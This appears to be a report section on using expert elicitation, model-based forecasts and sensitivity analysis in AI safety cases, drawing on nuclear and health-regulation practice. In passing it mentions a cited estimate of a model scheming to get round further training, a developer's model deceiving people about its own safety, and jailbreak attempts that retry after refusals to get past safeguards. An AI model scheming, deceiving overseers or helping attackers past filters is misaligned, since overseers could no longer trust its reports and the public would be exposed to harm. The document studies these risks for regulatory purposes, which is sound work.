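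The weights in any one study can still depend heavily on which test questions are used. A 2018 study of ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 test questions. When the researchers recalculated the weights using every possible set of 13 questions, eight experts received some weight at least once, and for seven of those eight it ranged from zero to all of the weight. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that their results support the method, not any particular set of weights. A developer allowed to discard three unfavorable questions afterwards could practically choose which expert's judgment to use. Developers should therefore register the test questions in advance and report the equally weighted result next to the weighted one.

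### What could serve as test questions for AI?

All this evidence compares test questions with other test questions. Researchers rarely learn the true answers to the questions that the panels met to discuss, so they can't show directly that skill on the test questions carries over. The case that it does is strongest when the test questions are nearly the same as the panel's own. Soares and colleagues describe a study in which experts predicted how often bacteria would resist particular antibiotics, and were tested with ten questions about the same resistance rates in earlier periods.

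AI developers have no such long records, but they constantly produce results that outsiders haven't seen, and they know which evaluations they will run next. Each kind of judgment in a safety case could have its own test questions:

| Judgment in the safety case | Possible test question |
|---|---|
| Has the model crossed a capability threshold? | What will it score on an evaluation that nobody has run yet? |
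| How much uplift does it give? | How far apart will the two groups be in a trial that is still under way? |
| How well do the safeguards work? | How many hours will the next red team need to break them? |
| How quickly will staff respond to an attack? | How long will they take in the next unannounced drill? |
| How many people will attempt misuse? | How many accounts will the developer ban for it next quarter? |

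Experts should seal their answers before the evaluation starts and leave them with someone outside the developer. Staff who will run the evaluation shouldn't take part, since they can influence the result. The last question in the table is the weakest, because the number of bans depends on how hard the developer looks and is poor evidence about the few attackers who could cause a catastrophe. Someone who predicts test scores well may know nothing about terrorists, so analysts should calculate separate weights for each kind of judgment.

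Very small probabilities are much harder to test. Suppose an expert says that each of 20 independent events has a 1% chance, when the true chance is 5%. There is a 36% chance that none of them happens and the error goes unnoticed. With 100 events that falls to 0.6%, but few panels will answer 100 questions, and no feasible number of questions could test a claim of one in ten million. Experts also may not know what such small numbers mean. In the human-error study that the NRC used to test its guidance, one expert reported giving some numbers with "no idea what they actually meant". Extra training made the panel's small probabilities more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate.

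Developers can partly avoid the problem by splitting a tiny probability into steps with chances of, say, 5% to 50%, for which test questions are practical. But the errors multiply along with the probabilities, so a panel that is somewhat too optimistic about each of five steps will be far too optimistic about the whole.

### Combining 1% and 20%

Suppose two experts estimate the chance that a model lets a certain kind of attack succeed. One says 1% and the other 20%. Their plain average is 10.5%. Another common rule takes the geometric mean of the odds, where the odds are p / (1 − p). The experts' odds are 1/99 and 1/4, so

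combined odds = √(1/99 × 1/4) ≈ 0.050

which is a probability of 4.8%. If the regulator's limit is 5%, the developer passes under one rule and fails under the other with the same experts and the same answers. Performance weights can move the result further. With 80% of the weight on one expert, the weighted average is 4.8% or 16.2%, depending on which expert did better on the test questions.

The plain average is right if one of the experts is correct and the regulator has no idea which. The geometric mean of the odds changes more consistently with new evidence. If a test result triples both experts' odds, it also triples the combined odds. The plain average of their new probabilities, however, generally differs from the probability obtained by tripling the odds of the old average.

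With the geometric mean, one very confident optimist can almost decide the result, which is a serious weakness when the risk is catastrophic. If the first expert says 0.001% instead of 1%, the plain average barely moves, from 10.5% to 10.0%, but the geometric mean of the odds falls from 4.8% to 0.16%. Because so many experts fail calibration tests, regulators should use the plain average by default and let a developer argue for another rule if its panel has a good calibration record. The NRC tells project teams to agree with the experts and the sponsor on how to combine the answers. The documentation should name the rule and show that the team chose it before seeing any answers.

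Analysts should combine experts' whole distributions where they can. Averaging the experts' best guesses is simpler but less accurate. Cooke and colleagues asked 48 experts how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The correct answer was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, while the median of their combined distributions was close to 200. Across 570 questions, averaging the medians typically produced errors 1.46 times as large as combining the distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as combining them with performance weights.

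### How good are forecasts about AI?

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to predict events related to catastrophic risks. Some were subject experts and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

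Experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to the scores that language models reached on three benchmarks. The experts' figures were 21%, 25% and 44%, and the superforecasters' were 9%, 7% and 20%. If the three results were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a 1 in 740 chance of all three. But the same rapid progress drove all three results, so this is closer to one large mistake than to three separate ones.

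Forecasters have since repeated it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions, including Todd's own. Todd had expected AI to solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, more than most other forecasters expected. AI had solved 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median answer was that AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics in about 2054. By October 2026 it had solved hundreds of important open problems. In November 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported a less cautious forecast, a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would at least substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems.

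Raising every estimate would be the wrong way to correct for this bias. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or economic output so far. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* reports that forecasters in an earlier contest underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. The bias is in forecasts of capabilities, which are more dangerous for a safety case to underestimate than to overestimate. A developer that argues its next model probably won't cross a threshold should have to show how its panel's earlier predictions of that kind turned out.

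Forecasts of AI risk have hardly any track record, and people disagree far more about them. Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the total variation in their panel's forecasts, and individual experts' own uncertainty accounted for the other half. A developer that consulted only one expert would typically miss about half of the uncertainty, even if that expert was honest about being unsure.

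Discussion may not do much to narrow disagreements about probabilities. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes an attempt to narrow disagreements about AI among 22 people. The concerned group, all of them subject experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The groups worked together to find the questions that divided them, but neither moved substantially towards the other. The plain average of the two figures is about 10%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives a probability of 1.7%. Neither would be a fair summary, so a safety case with a split like this should report each group's estimate separately.

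Some apparent disagreements arise because experts were asked different questions. *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a study of 272 experts, reports a chance of more than 10% of catastrophic outcomes if current practice continues. The institute's expert panel gave 2% by 2050. But the study counted an event as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion, while the panel's threshold was the death of at least a tenth of humanity.

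### Language models as estimators

Language models can answer hundreds of questions in minutes, and anyone with the same model and prompts can repeat the process. In their 2025 work on confidence in safety cases, Barrett and colleagues set up 50 simulated experts, all copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, with 40 assigned roles such as "Economist - Macroeconomics". Each gave a probability, received a summary of the others' answers and could revise its own, for up to five rounds. The researchers then averaged the answers, giving more weight to experts whose answers had changed less between rounds.

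They tested the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended, so it couldn't have learned the answers. The panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, who in some cases had over six months' more information, but its probabilities were less extreme. Avoiding extremes can improve calibration while making forecasts less informative, as with the forecaster who always says 30%. The researchers compared only calibration. GPT-4o-mini was a small model even in 2024, so the result is a poor guide to whether current models would do better or worse.

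A more lasting problem is that the method gives more weight to experts who don't change their answers, whereas Cooke's model gives more weight to those who are right. The panel tended to be wrong more often on questions where its answers varied more, which is some evidence that agreement is informative, but the result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. Fifty copies of one model also share its blind spots, whatever roles they play, which may be why SaferAI's simulated experts agreed so closely.

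Barrett and colleagues then estimated the probabilities of eight defeaters in a cyber safety case, running the process ten times for each. They got 69% (±5 points) for "Serious attacks may stay undisclosed" and 19% (±5 points) for a model scheming and getting round further training. These margins measure how much the estimate varies between runs, not how far it is from the truth. It is also unclear what outcome would prove the 69% right or wrong, since the claim is only that attacks "may" stay undisclosed.

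Stronger models now forecast about as well as the best people on short-term questions. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's benchmark. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that the human forecasts date from 2024 and came from individuals working largely alone. The institute acknowledges that its comparison grows less reliable with time and planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026. For some questions, the benchmark also gives forecasters the current prediction-market price, a starting point that a safety case lacks. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, calculated that none of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark, human or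 AI, had reliably beaten that price.

A live contest avoids the problem of old human forecasts. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to rule out chance. A year earlier, the gap was about 20 points. A team of all 274 bots did much worse than the best ten, so a developer should not expect to improve a forecast by adding more simulated experts.

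The institute now uses models to forecast catastrophes as well. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard that reports the median forecast of four leading models. In September 2026 it gave these probabilities that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity:

| By the end of | AIRO | Expert panel, May–June 2026 |
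|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

The models and the experts answered similar but not identical questions. For 2050, the four models' forecasts ranged from 1.5% for Anthropic's Opus 5 to 7.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so a developer could cut its risk estimate by four-fifths just by choosing a different model. The institute publishes each model's forecast, which makes the spread easy to see. The institute justifies using models partly by their results on ForecastBench, but skill at predicting events over weeks or months, whether in models or human superforecasters, may not extend to unprecedented events decades away.

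### Can a developer's own model help to make its safety case?

Because language models forecast well in general, a regulator has no good reason to ban them from elicitation panels. But in training its own model, a developer may have unintentionally influenced the model's answers about the company's safety. If the safety case has to show that the model isn't deceiving people, using its answers as evidence assumes part of the conclusion. Using another company's model would reduce this problem but not remove it, because companies train their models on similar data and the models may make the same mistakes. AIRO's four models all come from Anthropic or OpenAI.

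The developer's model can still look for defeaters, because people can check for themselves whether a flaw it finds is real, however trustworthy the model is. They can't check a reassuring probability in the same way. Regulators could therefore accept criticism from any model, but accept probabilities only from models that the developer doesn't control and that have answered the same test questions as the human experts. The developer should also disclose the exact prompts and every run, since someone who can rerun a panel for a few dollars can keep going until the probability is low enough.

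Repeatability lets an auditor rerun the prompts to check whether the developer reported what the model produced. The auditor can also change one piece of evidence and see how far the estimate moves, which is hard to do with human experts because they remember their last answer. Neither check makes the estimate more likely to be right. The regulator still needs test questions to find out whether a panel of models is accurate, just as it does for a panel of people.

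## Which sensitivity analyses show whether a judgment decides the outcome?

Checking experts against test questions takes time, and a regulator cannot examine every estimate equally closely. In the ransomware exercise described in SaferAI's cyber paper, nine experts each had to give 50 estimates for one kind of attack, or 450 in a single round. Sensitivity analysis, which recalculates a result with different inputs, can show which estimates could change the conclusion. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists sensitivity analysis, transparent assumptions and calibration against real data as marks of quality in risk models that developers offer as evidence.

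The methods are easiest to follow on one example, in which all the numbers are invented. A developer wants to release a model that could help criminals with a certain kind of attack. It estimates the harm as

extra successful attacks a year = attempts × baseline success × (uplift factor − 1) × (1 − efficacy)

Baseline success is the chance that an attempt succeeds without the model. The uplift factor is the number that chance is multiplied by when the attacker uses the model without safeguards. Efficacy is the share of attempts in which the safeguard blocks the attacker from getting the model's help. Blocked attackers can still carry on without the model, so their chance of success stays at the baseline.

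The developer expects 200 attempts a year, a baseline of 1%, an uplift factor of 3 and an efficacy of 90%. These estimates give 200 × 0.01 × (3 − 1) × 0.1, or 0.4 extra attacks a year. The regulator tolerates 1, so the developer seems to pass comfortably.

### Changing one input at a time

In a one-way analysis, the developer moves one input across its plausible range and leaves the others at their best estimates:

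| Input | Best estimate | Plausible range | Extra attacks a year | Value that reaches the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 200 | 100 to 400 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 500 |
| Baseline success | 1% | 0.5% to 2% | 0.2 to 0.8 | 2.5% |
| Uplift factor | 3 | 1.5 to 6 | 0.1 to 1.0 | 6 |
| Safeguard efficacy | 90% | 98% to 60% | 0.08 to 1.6 | 75% |

Only efficacy can overturn the conclusion by itself, although the uplift factor can bring the result exactly to the limit, so a reviewer with one week should spend most of it on the safeguard. Health economists often draw such results as a tornado diagram, a chart of horizontal bars with the longest at the top. NICE suggests this format for finding the inputs that matter most to a decision.

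The length of a bar depends partly on the range somebody chose. If the developer had given efficacy a range of 85% to 95%, the result would have run only from 0.2 to 0.6, and the safeguard would have looked less important than the number of attempts. An overconfident expert who gives too narrow a range can therefore make the most dangerous judgment in a safety case look unimportant.

Changing every input by the same percentage does not solve this. Cutting efficacy by a tenth, from 90% to 81%, nearly doubles the share of attempts that get through and raises the result from 0.4 to 0.76. Increasing the number of attempts by a tenth raises it only to 0.44.

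*Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (NUREG-1855; Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) is the main nuclear guidance on this subject. The NRC still listed the 2017 revision as the latest in August 2026. Drouin and colleagues note that analysts commonly change an input by a factor of 2, 5 or 10, and insist that analysts justify the factor from an understanding of the problem. For example, an analyst might halve the assumed life of a plant's emergency batteries because operators under stress could fail to switch off unnecessary equipment. Likewise, an AI developer should be able to say what would have to happen for efficacy to fall to 60%, such as attackers finding a particular way round a filter.

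### How wrong can an estimate be?

The last column of the table gives break-even values. If the other inputs are right, the developer stays within the limit as long as the safeguard stops more than 75% of attempts. This makes the reviewer's job easier, because it's hard to establish that efficacy is 90% rather than 87%, but a good red team may be able to show whether it could plausibly be below 75%.

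NICE calls the break-even value a "switching value" and wants companies to state how far it is from their best estimate. It also wants them to give the input's plausible range, since a switching value outside that range is reassuring. In nuclear work, Drouin and colleagues use a "transitional" probability, and treat an uncertainty as key to the decision if a credible alternative assumption would push the input past that point.

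A nuclear model can contain thousands of events, so analysts first screen out those that could not matter. They use an importance measure called risk achievement worth:

risk achievement worth = risk if the event is certain to happen ÷ estimated risk

They compare it with the largest value the decision can tolerate:

maximum allowed = risk limit ÷ estimated risk

In an illustration by Drouin and colleagues, a plant has an estimated 3 in 100,000 chance of core damage a year and a limit of 5 in 100,000. Its risk can therefore rise by a factor of at most 5 ÷ 3, or about 1.7. If a valve failure has a risk achievement worth of 1.4, the plant's risk would be 1.4 times the estimate if the valve always failed, which is still within the limit. Analysts then don't need to agree on the valve's exact failure rate, at least when they consider it alone.

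In the attack example, the result is 0.4 and the limit is 1, so the result can grow by a factor of at most 2.5 without exceeding the limit. A complete failure of the safeguard would multiply the result by ten, so the safeguard needs close examination. If one step of the attack already succeeds half the time, making it certain would at most double the result to 0.8, so the reviewer can set that step aside for now. SaferAI used similar reasoning when it left out steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time.

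The measure works only for probabilities, which cannot exceed 1. The number of attempts has no fixed maximum, so someone still has to judge the highest credible number.

### Inputs that go wrong together

Each break-even value assumes that the other inputs are correct. If there are 300 attempts, the uplift factor is 4 and efficacy is 85%, the result is 1.35. The developer fails, although none of the three inputs has reached its own break-even value. Reviewers can see such combinations coming by calculating the efficacy the developer needs:

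required efficacy = 1 − limit ÷ [attempts × baseline success × (uplift factor − 1)]

The requirement is 75% when the uplift factor is 3, 83% when it is 4, and 90% when it is 6. At a factor of 6, the developer's best estimate for the safeguard would leave no margin.

The result is 4.0 with the uplift factor and efficacy both at their worst, and 16 with all four inputs at their worst. How plausible these results are depends on how the inputs are related. If each input has a 1 in 20 chance of being that bad and they are independent, the chance that all four are is 1 in 160,000. But a model that is more useful to criminals gives them more reason to attack and to spend time getting past the safeguard, so one misjudgment about the model's abilities could make several inputs wrong in the same direction.

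NICE warns that best-case and worst-case tests become less helpful as the number of inputs grows, and that break-even analysis is unsuitable for an input highly correlated with other influential inputs. The developer should instead identify the inputs that share a cause and change them together.

When safeguards back each other up, it is essential to test them as a group. Suppose the developer in the example has two filters, each of which independently stops 90% of attempts. Only 1% of attempts get past both, so the result is 0.04. If either filter fails completely, the result is 0.4, still well within the limit. If both fail, it is 4.0, which exceeds the limit. A developer that tested the filters one at a time would conclude that neither could change the decision.

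Drouin and colleagues describe a similar problem in a nuclear plant that has lost its power supply. Operators may recover power from the grid or repair the diesel generators, but both depend on how much time the batteries allow. Analysts should examine these uncertainties together. To do this, they have to treat every event in the group as certain and recalculate the whole model, because they can't just add up the separate importance measures.

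There is a less obvious link when analysts estimate two probabilities from the same data. Two valves might fail independently, but if the analysts have misjudged how reliable that type of valve is, they have misjudged both. Nuclear analysts call this the state-of-knowledge correlation. If X is the uncertain failure probability of each valve, the average probability that both fail is

E(X²) = E(X)² + variance of X

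Multiplying the two average probabilities gives E(X)², which is too low unless the analysts know X exactly. In a worked example by Drouin and colleagues, each valve's average failure probability is 1.5 in 1,000. Multiplying gives about 2.3 in a million for the probability that both valves fail, but the correct average is 6 in a million, 2.7 times as high. Because of this underestimate, analysts may also delete an accident sequence from their model that they would have kept if they had calculated its probability correctly.

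The same mistake is easy to make with AI safeguards. Suppose one red team's results leave it equally likely that two similar filters both let through 2% of attempts or both let through 40%. Then 0.04% of attempts get past both filters in the first case and 16% in the second, for an average of 8%. Multiplying the filters' individual averages of 21% gives only 4.4%, which understates the risk by nearly half. NICE also cautions against the opposite error of assuming without evidence that inputs are perfectly correlated.

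### When the experts disagree

Return to the single safeguard, and let one expert put its efficacy at 98% and another at 60%. Their average is 79%, which gives 0.84 extra attacks, and the developer passes. The second expert's estimate alone gives 1.6, and the developer fails. Reporting only the average would conceal that the decision depends on which expert is right. (The choice of averaging rule, discussed earlier, is a further judgment to vary.)

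A leave-one-expert-out analysis recalculates the result without each panel member in turn. With two experts at 98% and two at 60%, the panel's result is again 0.84. Without one of the optimists, the average efficacy falls to about 73% and the result rises to 1.09, so the developer passes only because that expert was on the panel. In health appraisals, NICE wants companies to do something similar when there are doubts about a study. They should repeat the analysis without it, or with other data, and report the results separately.

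On a larger panel, this analysis can miss a lone dissenter. If nine experts say 95% and one says 60%, the result is 0.34, and it stays between 0.2 and 0.36 whichever expert is left out. The dissenter may be the only one who has broken such a safeguard. The developer should therefore also calculate the result from each expert's own estimates. For ten experts, a spreadsheet can do the ten extra calculations at once.

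Neither test can reveal a mistake that all the experts share. If they all relied on the same flawed red-team exercise, removing any one of them would barely change the result, and their close agreement would look like evidence that the result is reliable.

### How likely is the developer to exceed the limit?

One-way and worst-case results show what could happen but not how probable it is. Probabilistic sensitivity analysis gives every uncertain input a probability distribution and uses Monte Carlo simulation to combine the distributions. NICE has long required it. *Probabilistic sensitivity analysis for NICE technology assessment* (Claxton, Sculpher and colleagues, 2005) discussed the rule, then new, that every cost-effectiveness model must include this analysis.

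In the attack example, we can treat each range in the table as having a 90% chance of containing the truth, assume that the inputs are independent, and give each of the four terms in the formula a lognormal distribution. The average is then about 0.65 extra attacks a year, and the chance of exceeding the limit is about 16%. The average is higher than the original 0.4 mainly because efficacy could be much lower than 90% but only slightly higher.

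The regulator has to decide in advance whether a developer with a 16% chance of exceeding the limit passes. Nuclear regulators usually compare the average with the limit, and by that rule the developer passes. Drouin and colleagues report that in typical nuclear assessments the average lies around the 70th to 80th percentile of the distribution, so the rule is already somewhat cautious. In the attack example the average lies at about the 74th percentile. NICE also asks for the probability that the decision is wrong, which a committee can weigh against the consequences. For catastrophic harm, a regulator should require both the average and this probability, because two systems with the same average can have very different chances of a disaster.

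The 16% is only as good as the assumptions behind it:

- If the uplift factor and the share of attempts that get past the safeguard tend to be high together, with a correlation of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale, the chance of exceeding the limit rises to about 20% and the average to about 0.9.
- If the experts' ranges contain the truth only 65% of the time instead of 90%, the chance rises to nearly 30%.

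The second assumption is especially suspect, given the overconfidence in the studies that O'Hagan describes. Running a hundred times as many simulations would cut the random error in the calculation to a tenth, but the computer would still draw from the same overly narrow ranges. NICE requires companies to justify the distributions they choose and to run separate analyses if other distributions are also plausible. A developer could likewise run a separate analysis with wider ranges, ideally using its experts' record on test questions to decide how much wider.

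### When the formula is wrong

The analyses so far change a model's inputs but keep its formula. Drouin and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about a model's inputs from uncertainty about how the model should work and about what it leaves out. Changing the inputs addresses only the uncertainty about inputs.

The attack formula covers only the help that AI gives to attempts that would have happened anyway. It leaves out people who attack only because the model exists. If the release raises the number of attempts from 200 to 300, and each has a 1.2% chance of success after allowing for the safeguard, 3.6 are expected to succeed, compared with 2 without the model. The increase of 1.6 is over the limit, so the developer fails. Entering 300 attempts in the original formula gives an increase of only 0.6, because the 100 new attempts are also counted among those expected without AI. In the corrected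 formula, 50 new attempts are enough to reach the limit.

Efficacy may also vary over time. Suppose someone publishes a method that defeats the safeguard completely, and the developer takes two months to fix it. Even if the safeguard stops 90% of attempts for the rest of the year, its average efficacy for the year is 75% and the result reaches the limit. A safety case that relied on experts' estimates of efficacy on an ordinary day would then be wrong even if all those estimates were right.

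In health appraisal, companies test uncertain assumptions with scenario analysis, recalculating the result under each plausible alternative. NICE accepts deliberately implausible scenarios only to show that an uncertainty doesn't change the conclusion. If the conclusion holds at both an absurdly low and an absurdly high value, the committee can concentrate on other issues. Companies may also give each of several model structures a probability and average the results, provided they explain the weights. For an AI safety case, reporting the results separately is safer, because a weighted average of two formulas can hide disagreement as easily as an average of two experts' estimates.

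Nuclear analysts don't need to test alternatives to a model that has a published basis, has passed peer review and is widely used, which Drouin and colleagues call a consensus model. The exemption covers only the use for which people have accepted the model. No formula for AI misuse qualifies yet, so developers should always test at least one serious alternative.

The developer can estimate the most harm a known omission could add. The example leaves room for 0.6 extra attacks, so a missing route to attack that could add at most 0.1 would not change the decision by itself, but several such routes together might. Deliberately high estimates can distort the ranking of risks. If a developer exaggerates the risk from one route until it makes up 90% of the total, doubling the risk from all the others raises the total by only a tenth, and the developer may overlook a weak safeguard on one of them.

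No calculation can include a route to harm that nobody has thought of. Nuclear regulators rely on safety margins, multiple layers of protection and monitoring to guard against such routes. Results of 0.4 and 0.9 both meet a limit of 1, but 0.4 is better because it leaves more margin for routes left out of the calculation.

### Is it worth finding out?

Once a developer knows that the safeguard's efficacy decides the outcome, it has to choose between releasing the model and testing the safeguard further. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues suggest using risk models to find where more evaluation would help most. Value-of-information analysis estimates how much it would help. Fenwick and Steuten explained the method for an ISPOR task force in *Value of Information Analysis for Research Decisions*.

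Assume that the two experts are equally likely to be right, and that releasing the model would also help defenders prevent one attack a year. The table gives the net number of attacks avoided:

| Choice | If efficacy is 98% | If efficacy is 60% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 0.92 | −0.60 | 0.16 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Learn the truth, then decide | 0.92 | 0 | 0.46 |

Releasing now is better than never releasing, but learning the truth first is worth up to another 0.46 − 0.16, or 0.30, avoided attacks a year. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market* explains the same quantity as the chance of a wrong decision combined with its consequences, which here is a 50% chance of losing 0.60.

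The 0.30 is an upper limit, because real tests make mistakes. A red-team exercise that identifies the right expert 80% of the time is worth about 0.15. If it does so only 60% of the time, it is worth nothing, because the developer would still expect a slight benefit from releasing the model even after a bad result. A regulator should therefore ask which test result would stop the release, because a test with no such result cannot make the decision safer.

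Delay also reduces the value of the first year. If the developer needs three months to learn the truth, that value is 0.75 × 0.46, or about 0.35, which is still more than twice the 0.16 from releasing at once. Over the first year alone, waiting stops being worthwhile after about eight months. *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty* applies similar reasoning to chemical toxicity tests. It separates decision-makers who minimise total expected cost from those who must meet a target level of risk. For the second group, the analysis is useful when they are too uncertain to decide. For example, a regulator with a fixed limit is too uncertain to decide if it requires 90% confidence and the experts are evenly split.

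When there are more than two possibilities, health analysts use the results of their probabilistic analysis. *Value of Information Analysis Applied to the Economic Evaluation of Interventions* used 10,000 simulations to compare programmes for young offenders. For each simulation, the analysts compared the benefit of the best programme in that simulation with the benefit of the programme that was best on average. The mean difference was €46,000 per adolescent, or €176 million for the 3,820 who were eligible. More recently, *Modelling the cost-effectiveness of interventions to treat or prevent neuropathic ulcers* combined value-of-information, scenario and probabilistic analysis to appraise a treatment for ulcers caused by leprosy.

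Developers could misuse the method because they supply its probabilities and values. If the developer is 95% sure that the optimistic expert is right, the value of learning the truth falls from 0.30 to 0.03. The most overconfident developers would therefore see the least reason to test. If the developer claims that release would prevent two attacks a year instead of one, release looks worthwhile whichever expert is right, so learning the truth appears to be worth nothing. The regulator should set the value of the benefits itself, since the developer earns money from the release and other people suffer most of the harm.

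### What a regulator could require

Most of these calculations are cheap once the developer has built its risk model. A regulator could require at least the following whenever a safety case depends on a numerical estimate:

1. A one-way result and a break-even value for every judged input, with a reason for the ends of each range.
2. A joint test of inputs that could go wrong together, including backup safeguards and estimates based on the same data.
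3. The result from each expert's own estimates, and from the panel without each expert in turn.
4. The average result and the probability of exceeding the limit, first with the experts' ranges and then with wider ones.
5. The result under at least one credible alternative formula.

The developer can postpone value-of-information analysis until it has a realistic way to learn more and one of these tests has shown that the conclusion could change. The regulator should specify the tests before it sees the results, or the developer could choose the ranges and combinations that happen to pass.

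Drouin and colleagues ask the developer for more justification as the gap between the result and the limit narrows, and a short argument can be enough when the result is far below the limit. Because the gap is an estimate, the regulator should measure it only after the tests. NRC's draft guide *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities* (2020) is similarly meant to spare staff an in-depth review of a plant's basic risk model so that they can concentrate on key assumptions and peer reviewers' concerns.

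A developer that fails one of the tests has several options. Drouin and colleagues let a nuclear operator narrow its request, improve its analysis, or add protective measures and monitoring. In the attack example, the developer could release the model only to vetted customers, commission a better test of the safeguard, or add a second filter of a different kind. It could also commit to testing the safeguard every month and withdrawing the model if the safeguard's efficacy falls below 85%, which would leave some time to act before efficacy reaches 75%.

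## What should the record behind each probability contain?

A regulator can run these sensitivity tests only if the developer has kept every expert's estimate, range and reasons. Nuclear and health practice differ on what to keep:

| Question | Nuclear: NRC guidance | Health: NICE appraisals |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the experts? | The project team, helped by the specialists who will combine the answers | The company selling the medicine |
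| Does the report name them? | Yes, with each person's contribution | A technical guide funded by NICE says yes, but without linking names to estimates |
| What happens to dissent? | The report keeps every estimate and gives very different views as separate results | It depends on the method, and many companies report only that experts found a curve valid |
| Who can rerun the model? | For earthquake studies, anyone with the skills, since the report must allow it | The assessment group, and registered stakeholders who sign a confidentiality agreement |
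| What does the report or file contain? | All the data, including unused data, with the questions, estimates, reasons and replies to peer reviewers | The committee's papers, published with confidential passages blacked out |
| How long does it take? | Up to three workshops of up to three days each, plus preparation | About half a day for two quantities, plus a week or two for the report |
| When does a judgment expire? | The experts say how long it should last and what would require an update | A treatment with provisional funding gets a second appraisal |

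### Where the two fields agree and where they conflict

Under the guidance in both fields, organisers should prefer data to opinion, train experts about bias, and record each person's estimate as well as the combined result. The guidance conflicts mainly on whether experts should talk to each other.

The NRC requires experts to discuss their estimates, because questioning one another can expose hidden assumptions. Under the Medical Research Council protocol, which NICE gives as an example of good practice, experts answer alone and discussion is optional. The NRC acknowledges that some experts sway a panel by being persuasive rather than by having the better argument. It cites a review by Clemen and Winkler, who found that discussion and simple arithmetic performed about equally well in combining estimates.

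A developer could therefore defend either method, provided it records each expert's answer before any discussion. If five experts start between 2% and 30% and all finish at 5%, an auditor can ask which argument changed their minds. It would help to follow a practice from the NRC's test studies, in which the panel stays silent for two or three minutes after each presentation and the experts write down where they differ from the speaker before changing their own estimates.

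The word "consensus" also needs a definition. In a Delphi study, experts revise their answers over several rounds without meeting. Soares and colleagues report that researchers have counted anything from 51% to 80% agreement as consensus in such studies. At 51%, a panel of ten could report a consensus with four dissenters.

To guard against biased experts, nuclear organisers screen them before the work starts, while NICE relies on an outside group to find faults in the finished submission. An AI developer that chose its own experts and published only their combined answer would have neither protection.

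### What carries over to AI

Severe accidents are rare in nuclear power too, so a lack of past cases doesn't rule out the nuclear approach. A bigger difference is that nuclear engineers can list most of the ways a cooling system might fail, and Jackson and colleagues point out that classical risk assessment depends on such a list. This list is harder to write for a language model, because the model can be given almost any request, its errors can look like correct answers, and how it reaches its outputs is hard to inspect.

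Jackson and colleagues describe an adaptation by Wisakanto and co-authors that searches for hazards systematically. Assessors consider the model's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, what it can access and which parts of society it could affect. They trace each route between the model and the harm in both directions, then report the risk in bands. Even this search can miss a route, so the record should list the routes the experts considered. Otherwise a reader may mistake an estimate for those routes for the total risk.

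Unlike valves, attackers also adapt. OpenAI tested its Astra model on a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can try again after a refusal. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed would be 59%.

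The share of requests refused is not the same as the share of attackers stopped, even though real attempts are not independent and OpenAI's monitoring of high-risk users may keep an attacker from getting ten tries. The record must show which share the experts estimated and for which model, because a safety case for GPT-5.6 Sol could not use Astra's figure.

The people who know a safeguard best usually work for its developer. Soares and colleagues note that people invested in an outcome tend to overestimate the chance of a good result, even when they have no explicit conflict of interest. As in nuclear studies, staff could supply information as resource experts and leave the estimates to outsiders. If staff also give estimates, the developer should report those separately.

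The NRC's requirement to share every input with every expert is the hardest rule to copy, because an outside specialist may not have permission to read a working attack on a safeguard. Yet outside judgment is especially valuable there. Anterola and colleagues found that the evidence in their cyber risk model was weakest on how much the conditions of release affect the harm. They represent those conditions with a multiplier, which is 1 for an AI model that the public can use through the developer's interface, lower if the developer restricts access, and can be higher if anyone can download the model. They had to choose the values themselves. Where a developer can't share everything, the record should list what each expert saw, so that a reader can tell whether the lowest estimate came from the person with the least information or the most.

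### When a judgment expires

An earthquake study can stay useful for years because the ground under a power plant changes slowly. AI developers release models months apart, and a judgment that was sound for one model can be wrong for the next.

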